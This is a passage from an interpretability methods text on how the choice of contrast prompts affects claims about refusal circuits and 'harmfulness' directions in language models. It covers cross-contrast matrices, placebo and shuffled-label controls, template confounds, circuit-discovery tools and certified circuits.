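The reference value should come from prompts outside the test set. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a copying behaviour develops during training, averages over 64 prompts to get its reference values and tests on 192 others. The two groups share no names or sentence templates, so the averages can't contain anything specific to the test prompts.

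A report should also include settings that look minor. Méloux and colleagues searched twice for the circuit that a Llama 3.2 chat model uses to complete a range of years. For the second search, they changed how they combined scores across prompts and replaced average activations with counterfactual ones. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of inputs.

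### The cross-contrast matrix

A researcher can test how far a result depends on the contrast case by finding a circuit under each of several contrasts, then scoring each circuit under every contrast. These are invented faithfulness scores for three refusal circuits of equal size.

| Circuit found with | Tested with everyday prompts | Tested with edited twins | Tested with answered harmful requests |
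|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Edited twins | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Answered harmful requests | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Each of the three circuits scores 0.90 on the contrast that produced it, so a researcher who tested only on that contrast would report three successes. The circuit in the bottom row scores poorly on other contrasts. It may contain the step from recognised harm to refusal but not the components that recognise harm. The harm signal is still present when the activations outside the circuit come from an answered harmful request, but not when they come from a question about yoga.

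The circuits should be the same size, because a larger circuit is more likely to include components that matter for another contrast. Some contrasts may also be harder than others. A researcher can adjust for this by dividing the scores in each column by the score of the circuit found with that column's contrast.

Pomerants and colleagues filled in a matrix like this for four counterfactuals in their protein model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did something similar for ordinary tasks such as addition. They wrote variants of each task that changed its wording, difficulty or subject, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling test prompts.

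In 136 comparisons across three models, circuits transferred both ways in 43 cases (median overlap 0.54), one way in 86 (0.55) and neither way in 7 (0.45). Overlap would barely have predicted which circuits transferred, so the matrix should contain performance scores instead. The full matrix has been proposed for refusal but not yet built.

### Placebo contrasts

A placebo contrast compares two groups that shouldn't differ. A researcher could split the harmless set at random and treat one half as harmful. A difference in means always produces some vector, so the placebo shows roughly how large an effect chance and the method alone can produce.

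The groups need to be as large as the real ones. If activations have a total variance of $\sigma^2$ within each group, chance alone produces a difference with an expected squared length of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in each group. Splitting 128 harmless prompts leaves 64 in each half and gives $\sigma^2/32$. The chance error in a real comparison of 128 prompts with 128 others is only half that, $\sigma^2/64$. A fair placebo would therefore need 256 harmless prompts.

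Published studies more often shuffle the labels. Son and colleagues found that a probe for refusal in general beat the same probe with shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUC, while a probe for the type of refusal beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. Shuffling harmful and harmless prompts together has a drawback, though. With 128 of each, a typical shuffle puts about 68 harmful prompts in one group and 60 in the other. The resulting difference in means contains

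$$\frac{68}{128} - \frac{60}{128} \approx 6\%$$

of the real difference. If the researcher then scales the vector up to a standard length for steering, that part grows as well. Splitting only the harmless set avoids this.

A placebo should go through every step of the real analysis. The standard recipe for a refusal direction picks the best of many candidates (160 in Llama 3 8B), and the best of 160 useless directions may look impressive. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, puts shuffled labels through the same fitting, scaling and intervention as the real ones to test whether the method alone produces the effect. It also tests a random direction that matches the typical spread of activations, to see whether almost any direction would produce the effect.

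A test that shuffles the labels can make the evidence for a direction look too strong if it doesn't rebuild the direction after each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles. The evidence that the roles fall in the expected order was strong when the researchers shuffled the labels but kept the direction fixed, and weaker when they rebuilt the direction each time.

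*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that dividing a difference by its spread can make shuffled labels look better than real ones. The spread under random labels is mostly noise from the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the paper uses the raw difference.

If $k$ of $N$ placebos do at least as well as the real contrast, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

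With three placebos, $p$ can't fall below 0.25. *PRISM* (2026), which tests interventions on models that call software tools, uses three random vectors as placebos. It lists their seeds and says that they don't amount to a significance test. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models' output vocabulary develops in training, uses 20 permutations, which gives a minimum $p$ of 0.048. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares its directions with 500 random ones from the same layer, which gives a minimum $p$ of 0.002.

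A placebo contrast between two random halves of one harmless set can reveal chance effects and faults in the method, but not a confound between the harmful and harmless sets. If most harmless prompts are commands and most harmful ones are questions, both halves will consist mostly of commands, so the placebo won't show the effect of that difference in phrasing.

### Surface cues and shared templates

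A classifier given only the text can reveal some confounds. One that used simple word counts did nearly as well as probes on the standard harmful and harmless collections. *Learning to Read Out* trains a comparison probe on features such as a token's length, frequency and capitalisation. A similar comparison for refusal might use a prompt's length, its first word, its final punctuation mark and whether it asks for steps.

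High accuracy from such a classifier means that a shortcut exists, though the probe or the model may not use it. Low accuracy rules out only the cues that the classifier could have learned. When the contrast is made by one-word edits, the test set should include dangerous objects that weren't in the training set. Otherwise the classifier can succeed by memorising "bomb" and "grenade".

Researchers can remove a shortcut with a crossed design, such as the two-by-two design for harm and refusal, in which the suspect property varies independently of the one under study. Adding topic and request form would make 16 cells, and some would be almost impossible to fill because a plain statement usually gives the model nothing to refuse.

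It also helps to write down in advance which result would count against a claim. Son and colleagues tested whether shared templates explained why their knowledge-based and safety-based refusal prompts had similar activations. They reasoned that if so, the answered controls should be at least as similar to each other. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was 0.898 for the refused prompts and 0.938 for the controls, and the controls were also more similar in the other five models. This is what the template explanation predicts, but they present it as evidence against that explanation. Shared templates affect their main comparison less, because subtracting each control from its refused twin removes much of the template's effect.

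For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8, and their own circuits fell well short of that.

Researchers should keep prompts from the same template together when they resample. Suppose a study has 200 prompts, ten from each of 20 templates. If researchers draw 200 prompts one at a time, with replacement, they will almost never leave out a whole template. If they instead draw 20 whole templates with replacement, they will leave out about 36% of the templates on average, which tests whether the result depends on a few phrasings. *PRISM* also keeps families of related prompts together when it shuffles labels.

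### What the existing tools check

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that grades prompt pairs before it searches for a circuit. It runs eight core checks and returns a green, yellow or red verdict. For example, it checks whether the two prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, whether the model is right often enough, and whether the two prompts lead to clearly different outputs.

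These checks catch pairs that would break the method, but not pairs that differ in unintended ways, so a set that pairs harmful questions with harmless commands could get a green verdict. CircuitKIT can also write counterfactual prompts by swapping names or other words. Seth and colleagues caution that this may find nothing to change in safety prompts and recommend that users supply their own counterfactuals.

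They tried the library on 334 pairs of harmful and benign requests with a small Qwen model. It discarded 69 pairs because their lengths didn't match, and found a circuit with 256 of the model's 364 components. Patching with this circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and benign requests. When they instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was −2.61 on a scale where the benign requests define 0 and the harmful ones define 1. Reporting only the patching result or only the zeroing result would be misleading.

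The circuit did better than random sets of the same size, but it contains 70% of the model, and the result comes from one seed. The output measure was the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes", so a component that helps the model give any negative answer could count as part of the refusal circuit.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, finds a circuit from the examples that remain, and repeats this many times. A component is "certified in" if the search includes it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and "certified out" if the search leaves it out equally often. Otherwise the method abstains and drops the component. The certified decisions then stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, after any

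$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which they used for images, $r$ is 1. For three language tasks in GPT-2 small, it ranged from 8 to 59.

The largest guarantee comes from $p = 0.99$. Each language task had 100 prompts, so a typical run kept only about one of them. This test is strict because, to pass, a component has to matter for nearly every prompt when few or no others are kept with it.

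Certification made the circuits smaller without reducing their accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, the best certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits averaged 83% accuracy with 70%. But the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, with no other classes for contrast, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. This may help explain why the certified circuits reached 94% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs where the full model scored 7%.

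Anani and colleagues argue that certification removes components that respond to incidental features. For digital watches, the components it dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the ones it kept responded to watch faces. Hands appear in only some pictures of watches, so their influence varies from sample to sample, but the influence of a feature that appears in every example wouldn't vary this way. If every harmful prompt asked for step-by-step instructions and no harmless one did, a component that detected such requests could easily pass certification. These guarantees also cover far fewer changes than the 128 needed to replace 128 everyday prompts with edited twins.

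Benchmarks fix the contrast instead of testing it. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide four tasks, none involving refusal, for comparing circuit-finding methods. They give each prompt fixed counterfactuals because they hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual for a sentence about Mary and John contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name.

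Fixed counterfactuals let different teams compare their scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the benchmark to evaluate eight methods from three teams. But methods that use the same contrast as the benchmark have an advantage. One of its measures is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, a fast version of patching scored 0.03 when it used the counterfactuals to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used average activations. The benchmark always tested with counterfactuals, so the 0.29 is for a circuit found with one contrast and tested with another, an off-diagonal entry in a cross-contrast matrix. It doesn't show that average activations find a worse circuit for every purpose. A refusal benchmark could provide several fixed contrast cases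 for each prompt and report a score for each.

### Testing "this direction encodes harmfulness"

Suppose a researcher has computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 everyday requests and wants to claim that it encodes harmfulness. She first specifies that, in layer 14 at the last token of the request, activations should lie further along the direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones, regardless of topic, form, or whether the model refuses.

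She fixes the direction, layer and position before looking at new prompts, and sets the scale so that the gap between the two original sets is 1. Then she collects four sets of pairs, each varying one property as far as possible.

| What varies | Example pair | If it tracks harm | If it tracks refusal | If it tracks topic | If it tracks request form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A harmful and a harmless request about weapons, both refused | Gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
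| Refusal | Two equally harmful requests about weapons, one refused and one answered | No gap | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| Topic | "Who invented the bomb?" and "Who invented the piano?", both answered | No gap | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| Request form | "How do I make a cake?" and "What is a cake?", both answered | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap |

Before measuring anything, she has people rate the severity of the harmful requests to make sure the ones the model answers aren't simply milder. She also runs a text-only classifier on each set of pairs to look for unintended differences. As a placebo, she uses pairs of harmless paraphrases, such as "How do I make a cake?" and "How can I bake a cake?".

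Suppose the gaps are 0.60 for harm, 0.05 for refusal, 0.30 for topic and 0.05 for request form, and the placebo gaps mostly fall between −0.10 and 0.10. The direction then reflects both harm and dangerous subject matter, so the original claim is too strong. She could compute a new direction using harmless requests on the same topics and test it on fresh pairs.

A result near zero is informative only if the measurement is precise. If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 25 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.20. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so 100 pairs give about 0.10. Even with 100 pairs, the true gap for refusal could be as large as 0.15.

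The model's own mistakes make the top two rows harder to interpret. If it refuses a harmless question because it misclassifies the question as harmful, a direction that tracks the model's classification will show little or no gap for harm, just as a refusal direction would. She should therefore ask the model separately whether each request is harmful, and analyse the prompts it misclassifies as their own group.

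Even a perfect set of results would show only that the activations contain information about harm. To support the claim that the model uses this direction, the researcher could steer along it in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test, which distinguishes a judgement of harm from a push towards words of refusal. She could use random directions of the same length as controls.

Zhao and colleagues have already used mismatched prompts and this steering test, and other studies have varied topic or form. We propose running all four contrasts on the same direction, with predictions written in advance.

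### What good pairs cost

Carefully built pairs are slow to produce, and many fail checks. Son and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write their refused prompts from a plan that GPT-5 helped design, and people checked a random sample. Their 213 final groups came from 384 pairs that had already passed a first round of checks. The prompts are neat and similar in structure, so a result could partly reflect how models respond to text that another model wrote. Adding prompts from a second writer, and some from real users, would test this.

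Selecting prompts by the model's behaviour creates a different bias. For their prompt direction, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model consistently refused or consistently answered, which excluded the prompts where the decision is closest.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a direction correctly sorts 95% of clear cases but only 60% of borderline ones, and that 30% of prompts are borderline. Its accuracy on all prompts is

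$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.845$$

but a study that kept only the clear cases would report 95%. Researchers can keep the filter for finding the direction and still score the discarded prompts afterwards.

Everyday prompts are easy to collect, varied and closer to what people type. They can also yield a more effective direction, as Petrov found in one small model. It makes sense to use both everyday prompts and matched pairs, and to report each in its own row of the matrix.

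### Should a finding survive every contrast?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a finding changes with the data. Anani and colleagues regard stability as a sign that a circuit captures the intended concept. If changing a few examples changes the circuit, they argue, the circuit can't be expected to work on new kinds of data. On this view, a refusal circuit that appears only when yoga prompts are the contrast case is probably an artefact of that choice.

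A circuit can pass every test because it contains several mechanisms, rather than one that the tasks share. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits they had found for each task separately (0.92 and 0.60). But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

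Requiring a finding to hold under every contrast would also reject correct findings. In the four tests above, a true harmfulness direction should show no gap when only refusal varies, and a true refusal direction should show none when only harm varies. Requiring a gap in all four tests would therefore reject both directions, but accept one that mixed harm, refusal, topic and request form.

Defenders of stability can ask only that a finding survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new sample of prompts or a paraphrase. The disagreement is over which changes those are. For example, replacing yoga prompts with edited twins holds topic and wording fixed. On Lipton's account this changes the question, so a different answer is no sign of error, although the replacement might look like just a better way to sample harmless requests.

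That defence is easy to abuse, because a researcher could dismiss any failed replication as an answer to a different question. She can prevent this by saying beforehand which contrasts should leave the result unchanged and which should make it disappear. If the result then fails under a contrast that she expected to leave it unchanged, and resampling variation can't explain the failure, she should withdraw or narrow the claim.
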